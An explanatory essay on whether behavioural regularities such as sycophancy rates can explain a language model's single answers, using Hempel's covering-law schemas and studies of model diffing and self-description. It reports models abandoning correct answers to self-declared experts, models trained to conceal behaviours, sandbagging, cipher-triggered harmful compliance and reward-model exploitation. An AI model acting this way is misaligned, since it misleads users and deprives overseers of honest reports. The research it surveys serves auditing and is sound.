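# Can general regularities in a language model's behaviour explain its individual answers?

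## What a behavioural regularity is, and how a general law could explain one answer

A language model is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that takes in a piece of text (the prompt) and produces a continuation. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. A behavioural regularity is a general statement about what a language model tends to output for a specified class of inputs, such as "it answers in the language of the question" or "it gives way when the user claims expertise". Researchers establish these regularities by running a model on hundreds or thousands of prompts and counting how often each kind of output appears. People also use them to explain individual answers. For example, when someone asks why a model gave a strange answer, a colleague might reply that the model gives way when users claim expertise.

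That reply explains a single event by means of a general statement, a form of explanation that philosophers of science have argued about since the 1940s. They call it covering-law explanation, which means deriving an event, or its probability, from a general law together with the facts of the case. Hempel (1962), in *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation*, took the name from William Dray, a philosopher who had questioned whether historians explain anything this way. Whether the form suits language models depends first on what the general statement describes, because it is easy to confuse a rate over many prompts with a probability on one prompt, and that probability with a single output.

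### An example with invented numbers

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to side with the user at the expense of accuracy. In one common test, the model answers a question, the user objects, and researchers record whether the answer changes. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) calls a change from a correct answer to an incorrect one after a rebuttal "regressive sycophancy". One of its scripted rebuttals appeals to authority with the words "As an expert, I can confirm the answer is". In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026), cues of authority raised the rate of sycophancy whether or not the model's original answer was correct.

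The following case has the same shape, but all its figures are invented. A researcher takes 1,000 correct answers from one model and pushes back once on each. In 400 of the conversations the user claims expertise, and the model abandons its answer in 240 of them, or 60%. In the other 600 the user merely disagrees, and the model abandons its answer in 60, or 10%. Over the whole set the model gives way in 300 cases out of 1,000:

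0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.30

In one of the 240 cases, a user asked whether water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain than at the seaside, and the model correctly said yes. The user then wrote that he was a physicist and that the opposite was true. The model apologised and agreed with him. Why did it change its answer?

### Tendency, probability and output

A language model produces text in small steps. At each step it computes a score for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one); software turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random in accordance with them, adds it to the text and starts again. A setting known as temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the leading candidates. If z_i is the score of token i and T the temperature, token i comes up with probability

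p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

At T = 1 the software uses the probabilities unchanged. Halving T squares the ratio between any two of them, so odds of 60 to 40 become 36 to 16, or about 69% against 31%. As T approaches zero, the chance of choosing the most probable token approaches 100%. In that limit, a model that gives way six times in ten on some prompt at T = 1 would always give way, at least where one token decides the answer. In a longer answer, each chosen token changes the text from which the model computes the next scores, so a chance word near the beginning can change the rest of the answer.

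The reply to the physicist is one such run of draws, sampled once from one model on one prompt. If the same model were run many times on this exact prompt with the same settings, it would abandon its answer in some share of the runs, and that share is the probability for this prompt. The 60% figure estimates the average of such probabilities over a class of prompts, so the probability on the question about boiling water could have been higher or lower.

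*Check My Work?* (2025), a study of models in a simulated classroom, reports the probabilities a model gave to the options in one multiple-choice question. When the prompt included no suggestion from the student, the model gave the correct answer, B, a probability of 63.7%. Software that sampled from that distribution would return a wrong answer more than a third of the time. When the student mentioned a wrong option, that option became more probable, and the model answered B, C or D depending on how the student asked.

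How far an average can stray from its parts is clear from the work of Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, who tested eleven commercial models in about 760,000 controlled replays. For one part of the study they used 240 short moral stories and asked each model whether the action described was wrong or acceptable. They first put each story to the model 21 times, and the share of draws on either side served as an estimate of the model's probability on that story. Then they replayed the conversation with a user who disagreed, and again with the user's line of disagreement deleted, since a model may change its verdict merely because someone asks twice. The effect of the pushback is the difference between the two rates. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 a fairly confident contrary opinion raised the rate of changed verdicts by 25.5 percentage points over all the stories. On the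 ten stories where the model's own draws had been most divided, the rise was 91.7 points. On those where all 21 draws had agreed it was 17.5. Anyone who took 25.5 points as the effect on a given story would have been badly wrong about the divided ones. (Even 21 identical draws settle less than one might think: as Huang and Zhang note, they remain compatible with a probability of up to 13% for the other verdict.)

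The same overall rate can also arise from quite different probabilities for individual prompts. In the invented example, the model might have a probability of exactly 0.6 of giving way on every prompt with a claim of expertise, and exactly 0.1 on every other prompt. Or it might always give way on 60% of the expertise prompts and 10% of the others, and never on the rest. A test that runs each prompt once will return about 300 abandoned answers in either case. But the reply to the physicist would be the same on every run in the second case, whereas in the first it was partly luck, and a second run might well have gone the other way.

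Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two sources of variation with a standard identity, the law of total variance. If A(x, ε) is the score of model A on question x with random draw ε, then

Var[A] = Var_x[E_ε(A)] + E_x[Var_ε(A)]

The first term on the right measures how much the expected score varies between prompts, and the second measures how much the scores of answers to the same prompt vary. If an abandoned answer scores 1 and a kept one scores 0, the total variance in the example is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. In the first world, 0.06 comes from differences between prompts and 0.15 from variation among answers to the same prompt, while in the second world all 0.21 comes from differences between prompts. We can distinguish the two worlds only by running the same prompt repeatedly.

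Wang compared pairs of models on the same questions across many tests and found that resampling the answers typically produced more variation than the choice of questions did. Lowering the temperature or fixing the seed, the number that starts the random draws, can suppress the variation from resampling, but Wang calls both remedies brittle because they work only for the exact same model. Lowering the temperature also changes the average score, so the regularity measured at temperature zero may differ from the one users encounter.

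A rate over many prompts depends on the mix of prompts. If 80% of the users in the example had claimed expertise instead of 40%, the model would have given way in half of all cases (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.50), even though the model was the same. Researchers also differ in what they count. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) keeps only questions that the model answers correctly both before and after the answer options are swapped, then reports the share of these for which at least one stated wrong opinion flips the answer. This share measures whether an answer can be flipped at all, so it will usually be higher than the rate at which a single objection succeeds.

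### What is being explained, and with what

A local explanation concerns one output, such as the reply to the physicist, while a global description covers the model's behaviour as a whole or over a wide class of inputs. Either can use behavioural evidence, meaning inputs and outputs alone, or internal evidence about the numbers the model computes while turning an input into an output.

Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, proposes to sort explanations of machine learning by exactly these two features. He writes F for the function from inputs to outputs that a trained model computes, M for the model with its internal parameters, and ŷ for one output. Many familiar techniques go from M to ŷ. A saliency map, for instance, marks the parts of an input that most affected one prediction, and researchers usually compute it from the model's internals. A tester without access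 to the internals can still feed the model new inputs and study the results, and will then explain F by means of F and the new data. "It said that because it defers to experts" belongs to a third type: it goes from a general description of F to a single ŷ. (Räz had in mind predictors that return one output per input. For a language model, F has to return a probability distribution, from which ŷ is one draw.)

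Internal evidence can separate cases that look identical from outside. When a model abandons a correct answer, it may no longer represent that answer internally, or it may still represent it while producing something else. According to *Room to Reconsider* (2026), several studies have found that the correct answer often survives in the model's intermediate representations, the patterns of numbers between input and output. Counting flipped answers could not have shown this. But internal work also depends on behavioural work. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* reports how often answers flip, then analyses attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. For one model, Gemma-2-9B-it, objections without content flipped so few answers that only 12 usable examples remained, too few for the analysis.

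### Explanation by deduction

The classic account of how a general statement explains a single event comes from *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948). It begins with the example of a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops for a moment before it rises, because the glass warms first and expands, leaving the mercury more room. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands more than glass does. This explanation combines statements of particular fact (the thermometer is a glass tube partly filled with mercury, and it went into hot water) with general laws (mercury and glass expand at certain rates, and glass conducts heat poorly). Together, these imply that the mercury will fall and then rise.

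Hempel and Oppenheim call the statements that do the explaining the explanans, and the sentence that describes the event the explanandum. They set out the deductive-nomological schema ("nomological" means "involving laws") as an argument:

```
C1, C2, ..., Ck    particular facts of the case
L1, L2, ..., Lr    general laws
-----------------------------------------------
E                  the event to be explained
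```

A sound explanation of this kind meets four conditions. E must follow logically from the premises. The premises must include at least one general law without which E would no longer follow. The premises must also be testable by experiment or observation, and they must be true. Hempel and Oppenheim add that the same argument would have predicted the event if someone had produced it beforehand, so explanation and prediction differ only in whether E is already known.

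It is easy to write such an argument for the reply to the physicist:

```
C    The model had answered correctly, and the user objected,
     claiming expertise.
L    Whenever a user who claims expertise objects to a correct
     answer, this model abandons it.
-----------------------------------------------
E    The model abandoned its correct answer.
```

The argument is valid, but its law is false because the model kept its answer in 160 of the 400 conversations of this kind. A deductive argument with true premises may well exist, since one could in principle calculate the reply token by token from the model's parameters, the full prompt, the software and the random seed. But those premises would describe a computation and would not include the regularity about experts.

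Not every true general statement is a law. Hempel, in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*, contrasts the law that gases expand when heated under constant pressure with the statement that all members of the Greenbury School Board for 1964 are bald. The second may also be true, but it cannot explain why a particular member is bald, and it gives no reason to think that an outsider would have been bald had he joined. A law covers possible cases as well as those that have occurred. "In 240 of these 400 conversations the model gave way" therefore cannot be a law, because it only summarises a finite list. To explain an answer, the researcher has to claim that the model would give way at about this rate in other conversations of the same kind, including ones that nobody will ever hold.

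Philosophers disagree about whether such rough generalisations count as laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives the example of Mendel's law of segregation, which says that each of the two forms of a gene has a probability of 0.5 of ending up in a given reproductive cell. Biologists rely on it constantly, though it has exceptions. Some philosophers, including James Woodward, hold that such generalisations explain without being laws, while others, such as Sandra Mitchell, would widen the notion of law to include them. A regularity in a language model's behaviour has, if anything, a weaker claim to be a law than Mendel's, because it concerns one manufactured object that its makers can alter at short notice.

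### Explanation by probability

Hempel and Oppenheim had set statistical laws aside. Hempel took them up in the 1960s with the case of John Jones, who recovers from a streptococcus infection after a course of penicillin. No law states that penicillin always works, only that recovery is very probable, so the premises support the conclusion without entailing it. Hempel calls this inductive-statistical explanation and marks the weaker link with a double line:

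```
p(G, F) = r    the probability that a case of kind F is also
               of kind G is r
Fi             i is a case of kind F
=============================================== [r]
Gi             i is of kind G
```

The r in brackets is the degree of support that the premises lend to the conclusion. It equals the probability in the law, but that probability belongs to a kind of event, while support is a relation between sentences. Hempel reads the probability in the law as a disposition, so a regular four-sided die has a probability of 1/4 of landing on a given face even if someone destroys it before the first throw. A language model's probability of giving a particular answer to a prompt is easier to measure than the die's probability, since a researcher can run the same prompt as often as she likes and, with some models, can read the token probabilities directly.

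The reply to the physicist now fits the schema with true premises (true, that is, within the invented example):

```
p(abandons, expertise) = 0.6    when a user who claims expertise
                                objects to a correct answer, the
                                model abandons it with
                                probability 0.6
expertise(i)                    in conversation i a user who
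                                claimed expertise objected to a
                                correct answer
=============================================== [0.6]
abandons(i)                     in conversation i the model
                                abandoned its correct answer
```

By Hempel's own standard, this is still not an explanation. He counts such an argument as explanatory only if r is "fairly close to 1", because he thinks an explanation must show that the event was to be expected. He declines to name a minimum and remarks that any particular number, such as 0.8, would be arbitrary. But 0.6 is clearly too low, because it is much nearer to 1/2 than to 1, and Hempel agrees that a probability of 1/2 cannot explain why one toss of a fair coin came up heads.

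A coin's 1/2 probability of heads explains why 10,000 tosses gave between 4,900 and 5,100 heads, since that outcome has a probability above 0.95. Likewise, if the researcher drew another 400 conversations of the expertise kind at random, the model would have a probability of about 0.96 of abandoning between 220 and 260 answers. So the regularity gives a satisfactory Hempelian explanation of the count, but not of any single reply.

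Even a high probability would leave a difficulty that Hempel himself pointed out in 1962, which is that one event belongs to many kinds, and these can have very different probabilities. He imagines 1,000 urns. In the first, the chance of drawing a white ball is 0.99, and the other 999 hold only black balls. A ticket drawn at random decides which urn to use, and it happens to pick the first. The chance of a white ball is 0.99 if the draw is described as one from the first urn, but 0.00099 if it is described as the outcome of the whole procedure, including the ticket, and both descriptions are true.

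The reply to the physicist likewise belongs to several classes. One is pushback in general, with a rate of 30%, and another is pushback by a self-declared expert, with a rate of 60%. A third is pushback by a self-declared expert on an elementary question of physics. Nobody in the example has measured that rate, which might be 5% or 95%. Hempel later required that a statistical explanation use the narrowest class for which available knowledge gives a different probability. This rules out using the 30% rate, but it also makes the explanation depend on what investigators know at the time.

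Hempel's demand for high probability is disputed, and critics have built arguments that satisfy his schemas but explain nothing. Still, his account clarifies what it means to explain the model's apology to the physicist by its deference to experts. That explanation could fail in three ways. First, the regularity might not predict the answer well, since it raises the probability from 30% to 60%, which leaves a good deal to chance or to facts not yet known. Second, it might not identify the cause. The model also gave way 60 times to users who claimed no expertise, and perhaps self-declared experts tend to pick harder questions, in which case the claim of expertise might only accompany the real cause. Third, the regularity might not hold when the user says "I teach physics" instead of "I am a physicist", or after the developer has trained the model further.

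## How general descriptions of a model's behaviour are made

The researcher in the invented example decided to study claims of expertise before she ran the first prompt. A test of this kind finds only the behaviour its designer had in mind. To find regularities that nobody has thought of, researchers collect a large number of answers, then have a program, usually another language model, work out a general description of them.

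Every method reduces hundreds of answers to a few sentences, which leaves out much of the detail. Someone who wants to explain a single answer needs to know what kind of detail was left out, because that answer may be an exception to the description or an example of something too rare to be included.

### Describing one model at a time

*VERBA* (Doda, Javaji and Zhu, 2025) likens its method to the work of Zhong and colleagues (2022), who described differences between text distributions. A text distribution is a source of texts, such as the reviews on a shopping site, together with the frequency of each kind of text in it. A language model's answers to a set of prompts also form a text distribution, so a description of how two models' answers differ is also a description of the models.

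Two years later, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Report Cards*, had one language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write reports on other models, which they call students. This evaluator read a student's answers to 40 questions on a topic and wrote up to a dozen short remarks under headings. In the card for Llama 3 70B on high-school physics, for example, the evaluator credited the model with a solid grasp of Newton's laws but noted mistakes in identifying action-reaction pairs.

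The evaluator did not read all 40 answers at once. When Yang and colleagues tried that, the summaries came out too general and missed finer points. They used a loop instead, which they call PRESS (Progressive Refinement for Effective Skill Summarization):

1. The evaluator reads eight questions with the student's answers and writes a temporary summary of them.
2. If the existing card and the temporary summary together stay under a word limit, the program joins them end to end.
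3. If they exceed the limit, the evaluator merges them into one shorter text.
4. The program repeats the process with another batch, for five rounds in all.

The cards from the last round were better than those from the first on every topic where Yang and colleagues compared the two. But each time the card is full, merging forces the evaluator to drop or blur something, and a mistake that the student made only once in 40 answers is a likely choice.

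Yang and colleagues wanted a card to be specific, so that it fits one model and not another. To measure this, they gave a third model, the guesser, a quiz of three new questions, two students' answers to them, and both students' cards. The guesser had to match each card to the right student's answers. They call the share of correct matches contrastive accuracy, and blind guessing would give 0.5. With nine students and 120 quizzes for each ordered pair of students, every topic had 8,640 trials.

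The cards were compared with two baselines. In the first, the guesser saw four raw examples of each student's earlier answers instead of cards (two in world history, where the texts were long). The second was a mechanical rule that attributes the better set of quiz answers to the student with the higher overall score. This rule needs an answer key, so it was not available for Chinese grammar.

| Topic | Raw examples | Report Card | Overall-score rule |
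|---|---|---|---|
| Physics (high school) | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Chemistry (high school) | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Mathematics (college) | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Mathematics (high school) | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Machine learning | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| World history (high school) | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Biology (high school) | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Chinese grammar | 0.82 | 0.78 | – |
| Preferring immediate reward | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
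| Accepting harmful changes to itself | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.56 |

The first seven topics come from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. On these topics, the cards did better than raw examples, except in biology, where the two tied. But the cards averaged 0.69 and the mechanical rule averaged 0.67, so most of the cards' success could have come from conveying which student was stronger.

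On the last three topics, a handful of raw examples worked better than the cards. Yang and colleagues suspect this is because the examples showed the students' distinctive styles, which the cards were meant to leave out. When they removed the students' reasoning from the two sets of questions about AI risk and kept only the chosen option, the examples lost much of their value and the cards worked better. Leaving out style makes sense in a report on a student's physics, but phrasing is also a regularity in behaviour, and the card would not help a user who wonders why an answer opens with "As an AI language model".

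Contrastive accuracy also depends on which model reads the card. In a smaller test with five students, Llama 3.1 405B matched 78% of the physics quizzes correctly, while the much smaller Llama 3 8B matched 44%, which is worse than chance.

A card could also be specific without being about its subject. If a card on mathematics recorded only a student's verbal habits, it would identify the student's answers well and convey nothing about its mathematics. Yang and colleagues therefore added a measure of faithfulness, based on the Elo system for rating chess players. After each contest, a player's rating R changes to

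R′ = R + 32 (S − E), with E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_opponent − R) / 400))

where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and E is the score that the two ratings predict. They rated the students twice. In the first rating, a student won a contest on an MMLU question by answering correctly when its opponent did not. In the second, a judge model saw only the two cards and picked the better student. Ratings based on the cards agreed more closely with the first set than did ratings based on raw examples or the students' general standing on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking by human votes. This shows that the cards convey how good a student is at a subject, but a card could do that without one correct detail about when the student fails.

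One example in the paper uses a report card to explain a single answer that the evaluator had not seen. Llama 3 8B was asked to count the ways of choosing three cards of different suits from a standard pack. It multiplied 13 by 12 by 11 and got 1,716, but the correct answer is 4 × 13³, or 8,788. According to its report card, the model "struggles with combinatorial concepts". The mistake fits that remark, but so would any other wrong number, and we can't tell from the remark which problems of this type the model would solve.

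### Comparing two models

Describing one model does not settle which of its behaviours are worth mentioning. Model diffing avoids this problem by looking for systematic differences between two models, such as an old and a new release, or a model before and after fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of texts). *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods that need only the models' answers and produce hypotheses of the form "Model A does X more than Model B". Both start from the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and one answer from each model to each prompt.

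The first way follows *VibeCheck*, a 2025 paper by Dunlap and colleagues, and uses a language model throughout:

1. Gemini 2.5 Flash reads a prompt with both answers and lists the differences, for instance that Model A is more verbose.
2. A program replaces the models' names with a neutral placeholder and converts each difference into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for texts of similar meaning. It then groups neighbouring differences into clusters. Because the names are gone, "A is more verbose" and "B is more verbose" end up together.
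3. Gemini reads the differences in each cluster and sums them up in one testable hypothesis.
4. The program restores the names and counts how often each model was the one showing the behaviour. The majority decides the direction of the hypothesis. If the majority is below 65%, the program discards the cluster.

The second way uses a sparse autoencoder. As a language model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers for each token, and a single number in that list seldom corresponds to anything a person would recognise. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to reconstruct each list by combining a few items from a large set. These items, called features, are often easier to interpret than the individual numbers. For example, one feature might be active mainly on the syntax of tables.

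In the method of Jiang and colleagues (2025), a third model, the reader, processes the answers of the two models being compared. A program records which of the reader's features become active on each answer and selects those whose frequency differs most between the two models. A language model then labels these features, using texts that do and do not activate them, and turns the labels into hypotheses. The feature activations all come from the reader, so the evidence about the two compared models is purely behavioural. Jiang and colleagues showed the reader only the answers. Kempf and colleagues also gave it the prompt, because "Yes, you should do it" means different things after a question about helping a friend and one about hurting a friend.

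To see whether the hypotheses held beyond the original material, Kempf and colleagues used 500 held-out prompts, which had played no part in producing them. A judge model read each hypothesis with a new pair of answers and decided whether the behaviour was stronger in one answer, and if so which. It did not know which model the hypothesis favoured. From these verdicts they calculated two numbers:

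```
frequency = pairs where the judge found the behaviour
            / all pairs

accuracy  = pairs where it was stronger in the predicted model
            / pairs where the judge found the behaviour
```

Earlier work had used a score equivalent to frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1). A behaviour that appears in 10% of pairs and always in the predicted model scores 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. One that appears in every pair, but in the predicted model only 55% of the time, scores 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 as well. For explaining a single answer these are very different regularities. The first seldom applies, but when it does it is a reliable guide to which model shows the behaviour, whereas the second always applies and is hardly better than a coin toss. (A search that produces dozens of hypotheses will also turn up some that look true by luck, so it needs statistical control of false discoveries.)

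Kempf and colleagues tried both methods on three pairs of models and found them about equally good in frequency and accuracy, but the hypotheses differed in how abstract they were. For example, by direct count, 13.9% of answers from a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite contained a table, compared with 0.7% from the stable version. Both methods produced correct hypotheses about this difference. The language-model method yielded the hypothesis that the preview version "uses tables to present organized and structured information", while the autoencoder method yielded one about pipe and hyphen characters.

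Another pair consisted of a small Qwen model and a copy that earlier researchers had fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The fine-tuning made the copy give harmful advice on other subjects too, and both methods detected this. The hypothesis that the copy gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice had an accuracy of 100% and a frequency of 3.4% (17 of 500 prompts). The hypothesis that it gives shorter answers had a frequency of 82.6%, and its answers averaged 68 tokens, against 496 for the original. Sorting the results by frequency would therefore have put brevity first and dangerous advice near the end of the list.

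Even a common behaviour can have many exceptions. One hypothesis was that the Gemini preview structures its answers with clear formatting, headings and sections. The judge found a difference in structure in 87.4% of pairs, but in three out of ten of those the stable version was more structured. These exceptions presumably follow some pattern, perhaps in the kind of question, but the hypothesis doesn't include it.

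The 65% rule can remove such patterns altogether. Suppose Model A is always more cautious than Model B on medical questions and always less cautious on legal ones. If the prompts contain equal numbers of each, the differences about caution will form a cluster split evenly between the models, and the program will discard it even though both regularities hold without exception. Gemini could preserve the condition by writing "more cautious on medical questions" in the first step. But it reads only the lists of differences when it summarises the clusters, so any condition missing from those lists is lost.

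The third comparison shows that what these methods find depends heavily on the prompts. It involved a Gemma model that other researchers had fine-tuned to assume, without mentioning it, that the user is a woman. Neither method discovered this assumption, though they did find side effects of the fine-tuning, such as shorter and more repetitive answers. The fine-tuning had worked, since the model made the assumption when asked what to wear to a wedding. But only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts gave it much opportunity to do so. Kempf and colleagues ran each of those 57 another 200 times on both models, and fewer than 7% of the answers from either model assumed a female user. They then tested 513 suitable prompts from a larger sample and again found no significant difference. The judge also classified answers inconsistently, counting the phrase "especially for women" as an assumption about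 the user in one answer and as neutral in another that was nearly identical.

Two further systems produce descriptions that include more of the conditions. One of them, VERBA, compares small statistical models rather than language models. These models make predictions from tables of data, such as whether a patient has diabetes. A language model reads a sample of rows with both models' predictions, then describes where the predictions differ, including the ranges of values involved. A second language model receives this description, new rows and one model's predictions, and tries to work out the other's. For pairs of simple models that disagreed on 20 to 25% of rows in one dataset, Doda and colleagues report that descriptions by Gemini 2.0 Flash gave an accuracy of 64% where the two models disagreed and 83% where they agreed. If the models disagree on 22.5% of rows, overall accuracy is 79%,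 compared with 77.5% from copying the predictions provided. The correct answers gained where the models disagree are therefore mostly offset by mistakes the description causes where they agree. Tables are also a favourable case, because their conditions can be stated using a fixed list of columns, which conversations don't have.

In *BEHAVIORBOX*, Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) compared language models by how well they predict existing text instead of by their answers. They took about 80 million words from web pages, books, code and other sources and calculated the probability that each of two models gave to every word. They combined these probabilities with an embedding of the word in its context and trained a sparse autoencoder on the result. Each feature corresponded to a group of similar words in similar contexts, and they kept the groups that one model predicted markedly better. One such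 group was "were" in phrases like "if you were". Larger models did better on archaic spelling, and models trained for chat did better on dialogue. Each result includes the condition under which it holds, because a group consists of words in a particular kind of context. But how well a model predicts text that someone else wrote does not directly show what it would write to a user. The procedure also drops any group for which no coherent label can be found.

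### Training a model to describe itself

Asking a model about its own behaviour would be simpler, but ordinary models answer unreliably, and some have been trained to deny how they behave. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to train models to describe themselves accurately. They fine-tuned hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each to show a behaviour they had chosen, such as playing down fire risks or introducing mistakes when asked to correct spelling. They then trained a single adapter, a small set of extra weights that can be added to any of the copies. For each copy, the training data paired a general question ("Are there any unusual characteristics you display only for certain types of prompts?") with a true description of that copy's behaviour. In a second stage, they trained the adapter to favour accurate descriptions over invented ones.

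The adapter was also meant to work on copies with behaviours absent from its training. One test used AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours that they were trained not to disclose. An automated investigator examined each model and submitted ten guesses. With the adapter, at least one guess was right in 59% of cases, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. On new behaviours of the kinds used in training, the share of correct descriptions rose with model size, from 37.7% for a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% for one with 14 billion.

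Shenoy and colleagues use a generous standard for grading individual descriptions. They tell the grader to accept a description that names the right category of behaviour, even if the details differ. For example, if a model tends to write very long answers when short ones would do, the grader should accept "I have issues with response length", even though this could equally describe a model whose answers are too short. "I sandbag on math problems" is also acceptable for a model that deliberately does badly in number theory.

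The adapter's descriptions are least accurate about the conditions under which a behaviour appears. Shenoy and colleagues made nine models that gave harmful replies in cipher to harmful requests in the same cipher, and otherwise behaved normally. For seven of them, the adapter's output revealed at least once that the model complied with harmful requests, but it never mentioned the cipher. The researchers also examined two models that the UK AI Security Institute had trained to underperform on purpose. With the adapter, 33% of the models' descriptions mentioned some form of deliberate underperformance, against 15.8% for comparable models without that behaviour. But the details came from the adapter's training examples. A typical description falsely stated that the model gave wrong answers to questions about current events unless the user supplied a password.

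A list of behaviours can also leave out their shared aim. Shenoy and colleagues applied the adapter to a model that earlier researchers had trained to exploit 52 known biases in a reward model, the program that scores a language model's answers during training. The descriptions covered 16 of the 52, up from 2 without the adapter, but never included the aim of getting high scores from the reward model.

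The adapter also tends to describe behaviours that the model does not have. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tested it on eight versions of another model, Qwen3-14B, seven with a hidden behaviour and one control. The adapter worked perfectly on a version that adds French phrases to its English answers when the prompt contains some French. It failed on all 100 questions for a version that switches to French altogether, and nearly every answer described some other behaviour in confident detail.

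Kutsyk and Zieliński's remedy is to train a separate adapter for each model, using the data from that model's own fine-tuning. They run the model on up to 500 of those prompts and on an equal number of ordinary ones, and record its internal numbers just before it starts to answer. The difference between the two averages gives what they call the behaviour direction:

v = (1/N) Σ_i [h(P_i) − h(N_i)]

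where h stands for the internal numbers at one layer of the model, P_i is a prompt from the fine-tuning data and N_i an ordinary prompt. They then train the adapter so that the model's internal state stays close to v while it answers general questions about itself. With this alone, a model that had learned to reply in French might describe itself in French, or simply carry on in French without describing anything. A further term in the training objective therefore keeps the output in coherent English.

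Each model answered 100 general questions, five times each, and a question counted as a success if at least one of the five answers named the right behaviour. On average, the new adapters succeeded on 66% of questions and the introspection adapter on 39%. The share of all answers that described a wrong behaviour fell from 59% with the introspection adapter to 29% with the new ones. This measure of success is lenient. If each answer had a one-in-five chance of being right, independently of the others, 67% of questions would succeed (1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67).

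The adapter's training draws on the fine-tuning data, so the adapter might merely repeat what is in them. To check, Kutsyk and Zieliński saved the French-switching model at five points during its fine-tuning and trained an adapter for each. The adapters succeeded on at most 8% of questions at the two early points, when the model had barely begun to switch, and on more than half at the three later points, when it switched reliably. This supports the idea that the descriptions reflect what the model has learned, though the check covered only one behaviour.

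In another case, the evidence that a model's self-descriptions went beyond its training data seems weak. After fine-tuning on only false answers to trivia questions, the model gave false answers more widely, and a judge model classed 420 of its 500 self-descriptions as stating this general tendency. But independent raters checked a sample of the descriptions classed as general, from this model and two similar ones, and agreed with only about 30% of the labels.

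### Vague descriptions and stated conditions

Kutsyk and Zieliński acknowledge that their method recovers a behaviour but not the rule that governs it. Their model switches to French when the prompt contains a particular rare string of characters, and answers in English otherwise. They count the description "I switch to writing my responses in French rather than English" as correct. Answers that described this switch often also included an invented condition for it, such as that the user had greeted the model in Spanish.

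Compare that description with one that includes the condition:

```
Vague:    The model switches to French.

Precise:  If the prompt contains the string, the model answers
          in French. If it does not, the model answers in English.
```

To measure how much the behaviour depended on the string, Kutsyk and Zieliński used software to score each answer from 0 to 1 for how certain it was to be in French, then subtracted the average score without the string from the average with it. By the end of fine-tuning, the difference was 0.96. The precise description therefore comes close to a law about this model. An observer can use it to predict the language of the answer to almost any English prompt, and can test it on a single French answer by deleting the string and running the prompt again. The vague description gets full marks as a self-report, but it can't be used to predict whether the next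 answer will be in French.

The same goes for "It defers to experts", the description of the model that apologised to the physicist. It gives no rate and does not specify what counts as an expert or as deferring. A more useful description would be that the model withdraws a correct answer about 60% of the time when a user who claims expertise objects once. Hempel's schemas need a description like this, with both conditions and a rate. The premise "i is a case of kind F" can be checked only if the description includes the conditions that define F.

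## How a proposed regularity is tested

A precise description of when a model behaves in a certain way can still be false. For example, models with an introspection adapter described a password that played no part in their behaviour. Researchers therefore treat a description as a hypothesis and check it against new answers.

### Why striking examples are not enough

In the invented example, users claimed expertise in 240 of the 300 conversations in which the model abandoned its answer, or 80%. This figure alone doesn't show that such claims make the model abandon its answer. The researcher would have seen the same 80% if four in five of all users claimed expertise and the claim made no difference. To rule this out, she also has to look at the 700 conversations in which the model kept its answer. Users claimed expertise in only 160 of those, or 23%.

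In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish failure cases, which are single bad outputs, from failure modes, which are general relationships between inputs and bad outputs. One output is enough to prove a failure case but not a failure mode. In one of their experiments, a language model acting as an investigator sent half-drawn patterns to an image generator, gpt-image-2, which had to complete them by reflection. The investigator logged the results and concluded that the generator would get fewer than 90% of Chinese characters right. In a new test, the generator got 95 out of 100 right.

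Searching through many possible patterns makes false findings more likely. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. The standard analyses of the time reported brain regions that predicted social emotions. A brain scan consists of many thousands of small volumes, and testing each one separately will turn up some that match the pictures by chance. According to the same paper, sparse autoencoders and several other interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

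### Testing on held-out prompts

The basic safeguard is to propose a hypothesis on one set of prompts and test it on another:

1. Divide the prompts at random, and use only one part to look for regularities.
2. Write down the hypothesis, how to measure the behaviour, and the baseline rate for comparison.
3. Run the model on the held-out prompts.
4. Have a judge decide whether each answer shows the behaviour, without knowing which model or group it came from.
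5. Compare the rate with the baseline.

A hypothesis chosen because it fits the first set of answers will look good on that set even if the fit was luck. Fixing the measurement in advance stops the researcher from deciding afterwards whether a half-hearted concession counts as giving way. The source is hidden because a judge who expects the model to defer to physicists may read an ambiguous reply as deference. In the invented example, the judge could read the model's two answers with the user's message removed.

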